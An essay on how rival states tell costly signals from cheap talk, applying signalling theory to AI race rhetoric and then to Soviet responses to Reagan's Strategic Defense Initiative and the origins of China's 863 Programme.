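# Whether rival states react to AI race rhetoric or to costly actions

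## Cheap talk, costly signals and how to tell what a state is reacting to

In international relations, a signal is a statement or act by which one government tries to change what another believes about its intentions, resolve or capabilities. Political scientists developed the theory of signals mainly for military crises, in which a threatened state must decide whether the threat is a bluff. The theory is now also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). Officials, company executives and essayists often present AI as a contest between states that one side must win, and "race rhetoric" means public statements of this kind. A rival government that hears them can also watch chip controls, investment, military programmes and demonstrations of what new systems can do. When it then passes a law or starts its own programme, an outside observer has to work out which of these it was reacting to.

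Critics of race rhetoric argue that it is self-fulfilling, because a government that keeps hearing that its rival means to win and dominate will prepare for the worst, and its preparations give the rival a reason to race in earnest. If they are right, softer language would itself slow the competition. But if governments respond mainly to controls, budgets and weapons, softer language would do little unless policies changed too.

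### Why a rival discounts talk

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning it. A listener can ignore such a statement without thinking it false. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo explains why in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). Actors with benign or malign intentions could equally take a costless step, so the step gives an observer no credible information about their plans. For example, a legislator who wants money for domestic laboratories may declare that the country must win the AI race, but an official drafting a plan to cut the rival off from advanced chips may declare the same thing. A foreign ministry that knows this learns little from hearing the declaration again.

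Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little. Suppose that a Chinese official starts with a probability of 0.3 (the "prior") that Washington plans serious technology denial, meaning a sustained effort to keep advanced technology out of Chinese hands. An American leader then gives a speech about winning the race. Suppose further that governments with hostile plans give such speeches 90% of the time, and that governments with mild ones give them 60% of the time, to please voters or loosen budgets. The official's revised probability is

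(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

Now replace the speech with a costly act, say an order that shuts American companies out of a large export market. Hostile governments take that step 70% of the time and mild ones 5% of the time, because a mild government has no reason to bear the loss. The result is

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.21 / 0.245 ≈ 0.86.

The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. Hostile governments in this example are more likely to give the speech than to take the costly step, but the speech is weaker evidence of hostility because many mild governments give it too. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a hostile government is to do something than a mild one, which is 1.5 for the speech and 14 for the costly step. Brown (2023), in *When Signals Matter*, quotes the same condition from the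 literature on threats, where a threat can raise the target's belief in a state's resolve only if a resolved state is more likely to make it than an unresolved one.

By the same arithmetic, seven speeches with a ratio of 1.5 each would move the official slightly further than the one costly act, provided that each speech were independent evidence. Speeches from one government rarely are, since the seventh usually repeats the talking points of the first. The prior also matters a good deal, because an official who began at 0.8 would need only the single speech to reach 0.86, and might then remember the speech as what settled the question.

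Real observers follow this logic less consistently. In *How credible are China's foreign policy signals?*, Yoder describes optimists who treat China's cooperative signals as credible and dismiss its assertive behaviour as unrepresentative, and pessimists who do the reverse with the same record. Leaders may also miss costly signals and focus on vivid information instead, which Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention.

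### Ways of paying for a signal

When words alone are not credible, a government that wants to be believed has to send a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) gives the standard account of how. A leader can sink costs, which means incurring them up front, for example by spending money on mobilising troops. Or a leader can tie hands, which means creating a cost that the leader incurs only by backing down later. The usual example is a public commitment that voters or party colleagues will punish the leader for breaking, and this punishment is called an audience cost. The idea of tying hands is older than the label, and *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on American security commitments in the 1950s.

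In Fearon's model, when both sides play their best strategies, leaders never bluff with either kind of costly signal, meaning that they never send one and then fail to respond to a challenge. Leaders also do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged as a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffs in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

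Race rhetoric can itself be a costly signal. A president who publicly promises to stay ahead of China, and who would suffer politically at home for breaking the promise, has tied their own hands to some degree. An anonymous briefing or an executive's essay usually carries no such penalty.

Fearon's two types of cost differ in both their timing and their conditions. The sender incurs sunk costs now, whatever happens, and tied-hands costs later, only if it backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, treats timing and conditions as separate dimensions, which gives four combinations, two of which the literature had left unnamed. Installment costs are payments that the sender will make in the future whatever the rival does, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are payments made now that the sender can recover by carrying out the threat. A state that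 buys weapons or builds bomb shelters has already met part of the expense of a war, which makes fighting less expensive and the threat to fight more believable. Quek compares such a state to someone who has already packed when threatening to move out after a quarrel.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, applies this fourfold scheme to AI. It covers military AI and autonomy, governments' promotion of "democratic AI" (systems built around human rights and privacy), and private companies' release of large language models. The table lists some of the brief's examples alongside results from Quek's experiments, in which respondents rated from 0 to 6 how likely a country was to carry out a threat.

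| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the price depend on follow-through? | AI example from CSET | Credibility at zero, low and high cost in Quek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays on backing down | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
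| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers the cost on following through | Investment in models whose workings people can inspect | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Some of CSET's examples fit their categories poorly. The brief lists unilateral policy statements under tying hands, but a statement ties a government's hands only if some audience will notice and punish a retreat. The brief also deals mainly with how governments and companies can make themselves believed, which is a different problem from finding out what a rival has acted on. Its warnings are more useful for the second problem. A government can send a costly signal by accident, as when American talk of democratic AI risks a breach with partners who do not share those principles. Companies may weigh costs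 differently from the states they operate in, and several signals sent together may contradict one another.

Quek's experiments, run online with 1,707 American adults in December 2017, give the theory qualified support. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made a threat more credible than a costless one. Low costs did so only where the sender could recover them. For installment costs, even the difference between a costless and a high-cost threat was not statistically significant, perhaps because people discount future costs. On this evidence, a programme that costs a state little may be no more credible to a rival than a speech.

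The same data suggest that talk alone can have an effect. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of respondents found a threat credible although it had cost the sender nothing. In Quek's earlier laboratory and internet games, about half of the players who received a costless threat gave way to it, and adding a small sunk cost did not increase the share. The participants were members of the public and students judging artificial disputes, and the score for a costless threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how the question described it. Foreign ministries have analysts and long records of the other side's behavior, so officials may judge threats differently. Still, Quek cites a study in which a sample of political elites responded to costly signals much as the general public did, so there is no strong reason to assume that costless threats have no effect on officials.

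### Indices, or evidence that is hard to fake

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), before anyone spoke of cheap talk in diplomacy. Snyder's 2000 survey of that work, *Robert Jervis*, explains the two terms. Signals are messages that an actor can produce at little cost. Indices are evidence of how the actor will behave that is too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Later writers turned the pair into "cheap talk" and "costly signals", which left out part of Jervis's idea, because an index need not be a message and a rival can infer it from behaviour that nobody meant as communication.

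In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October, but Soviet sources suggest that the announcement did not immediately convince the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back down. Four days later Khrushchev wrote a letter proposing a peaceful settlement. Quek, drawing on historians of the crisis, lists three pieces of intelligence that had reached Khrushchev just before he wrote it. The Pentagon had raised the alert level of American forces, American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and an American journalist had let Soviet agents know that Washington was on the verge of intervening in Cuba. A bluffing government might well not bother to prepare hospitals, but the list also includes the journalist's tip, which was only talk.

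In AI, the nearest thing to an index is a product, test or deployment that shows what a rival can do. A model that anyone can download and try is hard to fake, but it is much weaker evidence of the rival's purpose than of its ability, particularly when a private company built it for its own reasons.

### When cheap words do carry information

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) raises the main theoretical objection to discounting talk. It begins with an episode from 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It had mobilised no troops and made no promise that German voters could hold against the government. Most theories of signalling imply that such an answer should have changed nothing, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

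Trager argues that a threat can be informative because of how listeners react once they believe it. A state that comes to see another as hostile may look for new allies, build arms, mobilise or strike first. A government that only pretends to be hostile risks these reactions for no gain, so hostile words from a government that understands the danger are some evidence that it means them. Trager compares this to a job interview, where an applicant for a pilot's job has good reason not to invent flying hours, because a successful liar would have to fly the plane. The threats are still cheap talk in the technical sense, because sending the message costs nothing in itself and the cost comes from the listener's reaction.

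In the earlier example, suppose mild governments expected a harsh reaction and so gave race speeches only 10% of the time instead of 60%. The same speech would then raise the official's probability from 0.3 to about 0.79. How much race rhetoric reveals therefore depends on how freely people with mild intentions use it, and there are reasons to think they use it freely. Bismarck's government was answering a direct question from another government about a particular war, but much talk of an AI race is aimed at voters, legislators or investors. An executive who is raising money would suffer little of the harm if a foreign ministry took the pitch seriously.

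In Trager's model, a highly resolved state may also hide its resolve to catch the other side unprepared. A government about to cut off a rival's chips has this motive, since a warning would give the rival time to stockpile. If the motive were strong enough that hostile governments gave the speech only 40% of the time while mild ones still gave it 60% of the time, hearing the speech should lower the official's estimate of the probability that the government is hostile to about 0.22. In the models Trager reviews, cheap talk cannot be informative when the two sides' interests are strictly opposed, so that one side's gain is always the other's loss. If a race were winner-take-all in this sense, nobody could learn anything from a rival's speeches about it.

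Trager also relays Jervis's general version of the self-fulfilling argument. One state professes hostility, the other reacts, and the reaction makes it worthwhile for the first state to take hostile steps it had not planned. The logic is sound, but it requires the second state to believe the first enough to spend money or take risks in response, and the tendency to discount cheap talk makes that less likely.

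Milder language, the remedy critics propose, has another problem. It is an attempt at reassurance, and Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve. A credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but need not hurt an honest one. Signals of resolve often meet that description, but convincing signals of goodwill tend to endanger even an honest sender, so well-meaning governments hesitate to send them and become hard to tell from hostile ones. Reassurance is especially hard for a rising power, because its good behaviour while weak proves little about what it will do once strong. Hostile governments also have reason to present an unfriendly act as being about a minor issue. A state that restricts a technology would want its rival to think the restriction is narrow whether or not it is, and the rival knows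 this.

### Information and material effect

Many of the acts treated so far as evidence also have material effects. An export ban gives a rival information about the plans of the state that imposed it, and it also leaves a data centre short of chips. If the official in the example had already been certain that Washington planned technology denial (a prior of 1), the official would have learned nothing from the ban. The shortage would still have forced someone to find another supplier, pay for a domestic substitute or do without.

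Fearon's pure sunk cost, such as burning money, by definition leaves the relative value of fighting and giving way unchanged. Very few government actions are pure sunk costs. Trager observes that building arms shifts the balance of capabilities directly, and that it also sends a signal only if the arms are expensive enough. Economic sanctions, as Brown points out, reduce the sender's trade and also hurt the target, so they both send a signal and change the target's situation directly. Chip controls do both too, as does a rival's technical breakthrough, which signals by revealing an ability and also changes the competition.

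Comparing a state's reactions to speeches with its reactions to costly actions is therefore misleading. Suppose a government barely reacts to ten speeches but reorganises its chip industry after one ban. Costly-signal theory predicts this, but the government might also do it simply because its factories need chips. The response itself gives some evidence of which explanation is right. A government that is only making up for the loss will replace what it has lost, while one that has drawn a conclusion about its rival's intentions will also start protecting supplies that have not yet been restricted. The two are hard to separate in practice, because any prudent buyer let down by one supplier will also reconsider the others.

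Announcements fall between speech and action. Quek notes that a government announcing a new base has not yet spent anything on it, only promised to. The sunk cost comes with construction, and the government may change its mind before then. Similarly, when a data centre programme is announced, a rival learns of an intention to spend before seeing any construction or chips.

### Five tests of what a state reacted to

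"Response" needs to be defined as carefully as "signal". A verbal response consists of statements, editorials or diplomatic protests, while a policy response changes laws, budgets, licences, programmes or deployments. A foreign ministry can denounce a speech the same afternoon at no expense, so its denunciation is also cheap talk. The denunciation shows that the ministry noticed the speech, but the self-fulfilling argument requires race rhetoric to have changed spending, rules or weapons deployments.

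Timing is the easiest thing to check. A response has to come after its cause, with a delay that is plausible for that kind of response. A regulator can tell companies to stop buying a product within days, while a national plan takes months to draft. Timing alone seldom settles a case, because the minister who imposes a control usually gives a speech about it the same week. People who rely on timing can also easily count the speeches that were followed by a reaction and overlook the many that were not.

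The wording of documents can show what officials had in mind, and internal papers are better evidence than public ones. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to establish what evidence American and British governments had used to judge their adversaries in three historical cases. Nobody outside the Chinese government has that kind of access to its recent decisions on AI, so researchers have to rely on public documents, which are written with an audience in mind. A ministry that wants a larger budget, for example, has reason to cite a foreign threat. A text that names a specific control and lists the goods to be replaced is better evidence than one that only mentions a difficult international situation.

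The size of a response also helps show what a state is reacting to. If a programme costing tens of billions of dollars follows a single remark, the remark was probably at most a trigger, not the underlying reason. A response much larger than the material damage the rival caused suggests that the government either expects worse to come or wanted the programme anyway.

Testing the last possibility means looking for earlier plans, such as drafts, budget lines, pilot schemes and existing procurement rules. A speech cannot have caused a programme that was already under way, but it may have brought the programme forward, enlarged it or helped its supporters win an argument. It is therefore useful to compare the plan as it stood before the speech with the plan as adopted.

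The most revealing episodes are those in which a government's words and actions point in opposite directions, as when it speaks gently while tightening controls or boasts of dominance while loosening them. Usually words and actions agree, so a rival that reacts to talk behaves the same way as one that reacts to actions. Even the mixed episodes can be hard to interpret. Brown says a signal is clear only if officials stand behind one position, which is difficult when a president, a Congress and several departments are involved. An observer with settled views can also pick out whichever half of a mixed message confirms them. The evidence to look for is what the rival government did next with its own money and rules.

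## The Soviet Union and the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1987

In an address to the nation on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed that the United States look for ways to destroy ballistic missiles in flight, so that its safety would no longer rest on the threat of nuclear retaliation. The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as "Star Wars". Because the speech came more than nine months before the programme formally existed, it may be possible to distinguish Soviet reactions to Reagan's words from Soviet reactions to American money and weapons. Historians can also read internal Soviet papers from those years, so they do not have to rely on Moscow's public statements.

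### What Reagan announced and what existed

Reagan aimed to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but he committed the country only to research. A 1984 White House statement held by the Reagan Library describes his 1983 speech as a decision to take "an important first step toward investigating the possibility" of a future that did not rely solely on retaliation. The State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) likewise gives the programme's purpose as finding out whether and how advanced defensive technologies could help.

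SDI had very little hardware behind it. *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* is an account by Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist. In the summer of 1983 he led the panel on directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) in a government study that drew up a five-year, $25 billion research plan. All the beam weapons the panel considered still needed many advances in science and technology. The most controversial was an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which the physicist Edward Teller promoted and Reagan's science adviser later called "a pack of lies". In Yonas's judgement, the programme had few if any technical accomplishments even in 1986.

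Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* dates the presidential directive that established SDI to 6 January 1984 and the creation of its organisation to March 1984. The yearly funding figures below come from Hale's (1987) testimony to Congress for the Congressional Budget Office and from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. They exclude a few hundred million dollars a year that the Department of Energy spent on related nuclear research.

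| Fiscal year | Administration's request ($bn) | Funds provided ($bn) | Share of the Pentagon's research and development budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | not listed | 1.0 | 3.7% |
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.5% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.7 (Hale) or 2.8 (Missile Defense Agency) | 8.0% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8.7% |

Fiscal 1984 began in October 1983, before the directive, so at least part of that year's money must have gone to research already under way. Funding then roughly tripled in three years, although Congress provided only about three quarters of what Reagan requested for 1985 and 1986, and two thirds for 1987. When a Senate committee cut the 1987 request, the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Committee Cuts 'Star Wars' Funding* reported that spending at that level would bring the five-year programme to $15 billion, against the $33 billion the administration wanted. A Soviet analyst who relied on the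 speech would have expected a much larger effort than one who followed the appropriations.

### The first Soviet reactions

Podvig's evidence comes mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The collection, now at the Hoover Institution in California, holds copies of official documents and notes from the time.

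Within four days of the speech, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused Washington of spurring a race in strategic arms. There was a serious argument behind his complaint. Even a missile defence that could never stop a full attack might weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, because a country that struck first might destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and could then intercept the few that survived. American analysts applied the same reasoning to Soviet missile defences.

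In August 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against weapons in space and announced a moratorium on testing its own anti-satellite weapons. These steps went beyond rhetoric, but Podvig attributes them to earlier Soviet efforts to ban space weapons and to a campaign by scientists, rather than to Reagan's SDI speech. The scientists had drafted their appeal before he gave it.

SDI hardly came up inside the Soviet government. Kataev's notes include the agenda for the third quarter of 1983 of the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development. It lists roughly 20 meetings, and Podvig could not link any of their topics to SDI. Podvig concludes that the political leaders, the military and the defence industry did not yet appreciate the programme's scale or take it into account in planning Soviet forces. This is unsurprising, since the Americans had not yet settled the programme's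 scale.

The Soviet Union reacted more strongly that autumn, when the United States began to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Europe that could in theory hit Soviet targets at very short notice. In response, it walked out of arms control negotiations.

In response to the speech, the Military Industrial Commission soon set up a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons. Its main conclusion was that even prototype weapons were unlikely to be deployed before about 2000. Soviet engineers also had reasons for doubt from their own work. They had spent years on Terra-3, an anti-missile laser system that the government ended in 1978 because it could not perform well enough to intercept warheads. The study was inexpensive to commission, and its findings gave the leadership no reason to hurry.

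### Kontakt and Skif

The Soviet government approved two anti-satellite projects in late 1984, and they had very different connections to American activity. One of them, Kontakt, was a rocket that a modified MiG-31 fighter would launch at satellites in low orbits. The United States was developing a similar weapon outside SDI, and tested it on 21 January and 13 November 1984. The Soviet government approved Kontakt on 27 November, two weeks after the second test. Podvig regards it as clearly a direct response to the American system. Kontakt's backers argued that the Soviet Union had to develop systems like those of the United States. This argument had worked before, so they did not present the project as an answer to SDI.

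The designers had probably prepared the proposal before the November test, since two weeks is hardly long enough to conceive a weapon and get it through a government. The test may have affected only the timing of the leadership's signature. Even so, the designers were responding to evidence of capability, an actual rocket carried by an aircraft, although neither American test had yet tried to intercept a satellite.

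Skif was closer to the popular picture of Star Wars. Its designers had been working since 1976 to put a laser in orbit to attack satellites. By 1984 they had produced no hardware because they lacked a laser suitable for space. That August the responsible ministry ordered a demonstration spacecraft, Skif-D, which would carry a laser from an airborne project, and the government approved the plan on 24 December.

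Podvig found no direct evidence that the ministry revived Skif in response to SDI, although the timing would fit, since SDI had acquired an organisation that spring. He thinks the ministry most likely revived Skif because Energiya, the heavy rocket that could lift it, was approaching its first flights. He also thinks SDI probably made it easier for Soviet industry to lobby for systems of this kind.

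The project with a clear American cause was a response to a weapon the Americans were testing. The other, which resembled SDI, had begun seven years before Reagan's speech. This suggests that the Soviet Union reacted more to weapons than to rhetoric, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because Soviet designers could copy an air-launched rocket, whereas nobody knew how to build the shield Reagan had described.

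### The July 1985 programmes

The largest Soviet response came almost 28 months after the speech. On 15 July 1985 the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two collections of research and development projects. D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based missile defences, with the system around Moscow at its centre. SK-1000, under the Ministry of General Machine Building, covered defences in space and anti-satellite weapons. The stated aim was to have a technical base ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multi-layered missile defence, but the leadership did not commit to deploying anything.

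By then Moscow had much more than a speech to react to. Congress had funded SDI for two years, and the administration wanted to more than double the program's budget in the third. Washington was also debating whether to stop observing the SALT II treaty, which limited both sides' long-range nuclear forces. That debate added to the impression in Moscow that arms control was collapsing. The timing of the Soviet reaction fits a response to funding and treaty policy better than a response to Reagan's words.

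However, most of the projects in the two programmes already existed, which suggests that much of the impetus came from inside the Soviet Union. The table shows the origins and fates of some of the main projects, along with two that the government later grouped under other programmes.

| Project | Purpose | Origin | Programme | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Defending the Moscow region against missiles | Approved in 1978 | D-20 | Entered experimental service in December 1989 |
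| Skif | Attacking satellites with a laser in orbit | 1976 | SK-1000 | Work stopped by September 1987 |
| Kaskad | Attacking satellites with interceptors in orbit | 1976 | SK-1000 | Nominally active in 1990, probably ended soon after |
| Naryad-V | Attacking satellites with interceptors on silo-based missiles | New in 1985 | SK-1000 | One interceptor flight test, in November 1990 |
| Kamin | Placing mines in space | New in 1985 | SK-1000 | Nominally active in 1990, probably ended soon after |
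| Kontakt | Attacking satellites from a fighter aircraft | Approved in November 1984 | Kontseptsiya-R (1987) | The interceptor never reached flight tests |
| Albatros | Evading defences with a gliding warhead | Approved in February 1987 | SP-2000 | Missile cancelled in 1989; the glider flew twice in 1990 |

The Ministry of General Machine Building also put almost all the country's space launchers and satellites into SK-1000, including the Mir space station, which had nothing to do with stopping missiles. Podvig thinks industry probably saw this as a way to get more reliable access to resources. M. I. Gerasev of the Soviet Institute for the USA and Canada, whom Yonas quotes, similarly recalled zealots who "came running with comprehensive projects expecting to be showered with funds".

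The design bureau NPO Mashinostroyeniya used SDI to promote its Albatros project, presenting the project's gliding warhead as one more way to defeat the American shield. It was then the only missile bureau not developing an intercontinental missile for combat use, and Podvig believes it saw Albatros as a way to get a missile of its own.

Velikhov's sceptical findings did not stop any of this. Internal reports had also recommended continued research on beam weapons, and this may have helped industry make its case. Some political and military leaders worried that missile defences would be destabilising, but Podvig says these worries played essentially no part, because the defence industry did not normally consider them in its decisions. The leaders who had these worries also had no alternative to offer in the summer of 1985.

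This episode gives some support to the self-fulfilling argument, though Jervis's version of that argument depends on belief. Soviet designers had projects to sell, and SDI gave them a better argument for funding whether or not they believed a shield would work. However, they could have made much the same argument from American budget documents, so the episode does not show that the rhetoric was necessary.

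### Capabilities and assurances

Reagan had presented SDI as a peaceful project, but Soviet leaders did not accept his assurances. They usually called the American systems "space-strike weapons". According to *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008), the term reflected a real fear that lasers powerful enough to destroy a rising missile could also hit targets on the ground with almost no warning. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, raised this fear in a letter to Reagan that June. He wrote that neither side could rely on assurances of good intentions, because a weapon is "evaluated by its capabilities, but not by public statements regarding its mission".

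Reagan replied in November that the United States did not intend to use the programme to gain any advantage. The assurance was non-binding and had no visible effect. American scientists who briefed the State Department in March 1986 concluded that space-strike weapons were technically feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones. Reagan made the same point to Gorbachev that October, again without success.

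Gorbachev's rule about capabilities was hard to apply because the weapons in his letter did not exist. Soviet leaders had to judge American capabilities largely from projections, some of them made by people with a stake in them. The Soviet space scientist Roald Sagdeev later said, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." Yonas quotes briefings in which Gorbachev was told that full-scale development of X-ray lasers and other beam weapons would begin in the second half of the 1990s, and that Soviet research on space-based defences lagged four to five years behind. Such forecasts are easy to make, but they reached Gorbachev as technical evidence.

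In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers whether they should perhaps be less afraid of SDI, and said they ought to overcome their obsession with it.

### Reykjavik and the cheaper response

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and nearly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev repeatedly insisted that SDI testing be confined to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

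On 14 October, two days after the meeting ended, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, told the Ministry of Defence to propose how to structure Soviet nuclear forces if the two countries agreed on cuts. It also told the military and the defence industry to speed up work on ways of defeating an American shield. The leadership approved the results in the summer of 1987 as two further programmes, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") and Kontseptsiya-R ("concept R").

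Protivodeystviye covered changes to the missiles. A missile is most exposed while its engines are burning, before it has released its warheads and decoys, so designers planned engines that would shorten this phase. They planned to coat missiles with heat-absorbing material and to rotate them so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot. Designers also studied giving the heavy SS-18 missile eight second stages, which would have given the defence many targets much earlier in the flight. Kontseptsiya-R focused on shooting down the shield's satellites, and its weapons included Kontakt.

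These measures mostly used proven technology and were cheap by Soviet estimates. Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000. Podvig (2013) puts the cost of technical countermeasures at no more than 5% of that of the Soviet Union's own SDI-like programme.

The government never put the Protivodeystviye measures into effect. Planners meant to use them only if arms reduction talks failed or the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited missile defences. Soviet forces were also in the middle of a modernisation cycle, and any changes would have had to wait for the next generation of weapons in the mid-1990s. Having a plan was still useful because it allowed leaders to agree to reductions without first stopping SDI.

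The change in Soviet priorities is clearest in the Skif program, which went from being part of the plan for preserving the strategic balance in 1985 to being an embarrassment in negotiations by 1987. In July 1985 the leadership wanted the spacecraft in orbit so quickly that it accepted a mock-up, Skif-DM, which was to fly in 1986. The launch slipped, and engineers used the time to add a targeting system and practice targets. In February 1987, after Reykjavik had drawn attention to weapons tests in space, the commission in charge cancelled those experiments because they could look like a weapons test. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May the Energiya rocket worked, but a guidance fault kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. By September all work on its successor had stopped.

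Early in 1987 Gorbachev also stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed in Washington in December. Podvig attributes the change largely to confidence in the countermeasures. The dates do not fit this explanation perfectly, because Gorbachev dropped the condition months before the government approved the two programmes. However, a Soviet memorandum of January 1987 already set out many of the measures, so he may well have known of a cheap way to respond when he dropped the condition.

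Others credit the change in Soviet policy to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had just returned from internal exile and criticised linking arms cuts to SDI at a Moscow forum that February. Westwick doubts that one speech changed the policy, and notes that opposition to SDI continued. At the Washington summit Gorbachev told Reagan, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work." Yet his negotiators went on linking SDI to cuts in long-range weapons until 1989. By then Congress had reduced American support for the programme, and its managers were moving from beam weapons to small rocket interceptors that posed no threat to targets on the ground.

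### Did the initiative force Soviet concessions?

Many American accounts of these years give SDI a larger role. John Lewis Gaddis, a leading Cold War historian, wrote of the Soviets that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge" towards internal reform. On this view, Soviet leaders made concessions and eventually accepted defeat because they faced the prospect of a technological contest that their economy could not sustain.

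The best evidence for this view is Gorbachev's behaviour. At Reykjavik he offered deep cuts in missiles but was willing to lose the agreement over where the Americans could test SDI. Before the summit he had said that the Soviet Union risked being "drawn into an arms race that is beyond our strength", and would lose it because the existing race was already at the limit of what the country could do. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced the Americans already had a successful technology. Supporters of this view also note that the Soviet Union returned to arms talks after its 1983 walkout and insisted that the new talks cover space weapons.

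Podvig replies that the Soviet Union returned to negotiations with much the same positions it had held in 1983, and that it should have offered something in exchange if its main aim had been to stop SDI. Soviet negotiators wanted to discuss space weapons because they had long believed that neither side could safely cut its missiles while the other was free to build defences. At Reykjavik, the two sides failed to agree on cuts because of SDI. In Podvig's reading, Gorbachev wanted reductions for their own sake, but his defence industry was telling him that they were impossible while SDI continued. Podvig therefore sees Gorbachev's effort to limit SDI as, in effect, a request for American help in restraining the Soviet defence industry.

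Podvig's evidence on the economic argument is strong. Few of the anti-SDI projects were new, and most never went beyond paper. The expensive ones, such as the Moscow defence system and the Energiya rocket, had budgets long before 1983. The effectiveness of military spending did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. Estimates of Soviet military costs are very unreliable, so Podvig relies mainly on records of what the country built and tested, which show no great surge. SDI also failed to persuade the Soviet Union that missiles were a poor investment, which some of its American supporters had hoped it would do. Soviet designers responded by working on missiles that could get through a shield.

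His case is weaker on what Gorbachev feared. He writes that the cost of the arms race was very far down the leadership's list of concerns at the time of Reykjavik, which is hard to reconcile with what Gorbachev said before leaving for the summit. A leader can worry about the cost of a future race even when the current programme is affordable. Kataev's papers also come from the defence industry's side of the government, and are a better guide to weapons projects than to the general secretary's private reasoning. Velikhov and Sagdeev, who advised Gorbachev, both dismissed the idea that SDI had brought down the Soviet Union, which Sagdeev called "nonsense". But they had doubted the programme from early on, so they had a reason to defend that judgement.

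The evidence is therefore consistent with SDI having worried Gorbachev without bankrupting the Soviet Union. If it did worry him, the 1983 speech was only part of the reason. By the Reykjavik summit, Congress had been increasing the programme's budget for three years, and Soviet ministries had plans ready for a race.

### China's 863 Programme

China, which had no part in the contest over SDI, began a large technology programme during the same years. On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists sent a proposal directly to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader. Two days later Deng wrote that the matter needed an immediate decision. That autumn the leadership approved the 863 Programme, named after the year and month of the proposal, with a budget of ten billion yuan. According to Xinmin Weekly (2019), China's total government spending that year was only about 200 billion yuan, and one of the four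 scientists, Wang Ganchang, had felt able to suggest no more than 200 million a year.

Some accounts treat the programme as a direct reply to Reagan. Kulacki (2017) describes the scientists' report as being about the need to respond to SDI, under the heading "China Responds to Star Wars". Zhan (2024), in *美国"星球大战"计划与中国国防战略的转型*, a study of Star Wars and Chinese defence strategy, argues that China first criticised SDI, then quickly changed its position after the scientists wrote.

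The scientists' proposal was broader. It was titled "Recommendations Concerning Research to Keep Pace with Foreign Strategic High Technology Development", and *China Takes Another Step Forward in Space* quotes one of its stated aims, that China should "claim a seat at the table of the international club". Gewirtz, in *Futurists of Beijing*, reports that the scientists began with the "global New Technological Revolution" and the fierce international competition to profit from it, mentioned efforts on both sides of the Iron Curtain, and proposed combining civilian and military work while putting civilian interests first. Liu (2019), in *863计划*, a magazine history of the programme, adds their warnings that China could not buy real high technology and that starting late would mean accepting backwardness. Liu names SDI as part of the background, along with Europe's Eureka research programme and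 a ten-year Japanese science policy. Neither Gewirtz's nor Liu's summary presents an American missile shield as the threat that the four scientists wanted China to meet.

Gewirtz shows that the programme continued work that had been under way for more than two years. In October 1983 China's premier, Zhao Ziyang, had launched a drive to respond to the New Technological Revolution, drawing on *The Third Wave* by the American futurist Alvin Toffler. By 1985 the drive had produced research groups, a new policy centre and reforms to science funding. Deng's note of March 1986 put Zhao in charge of the scientists' proposal. But official histories removed Zhao after his fall in 1989, and a widely used version of the note leaves out his name, which makes the programme look like a sudden reaction to a letter.

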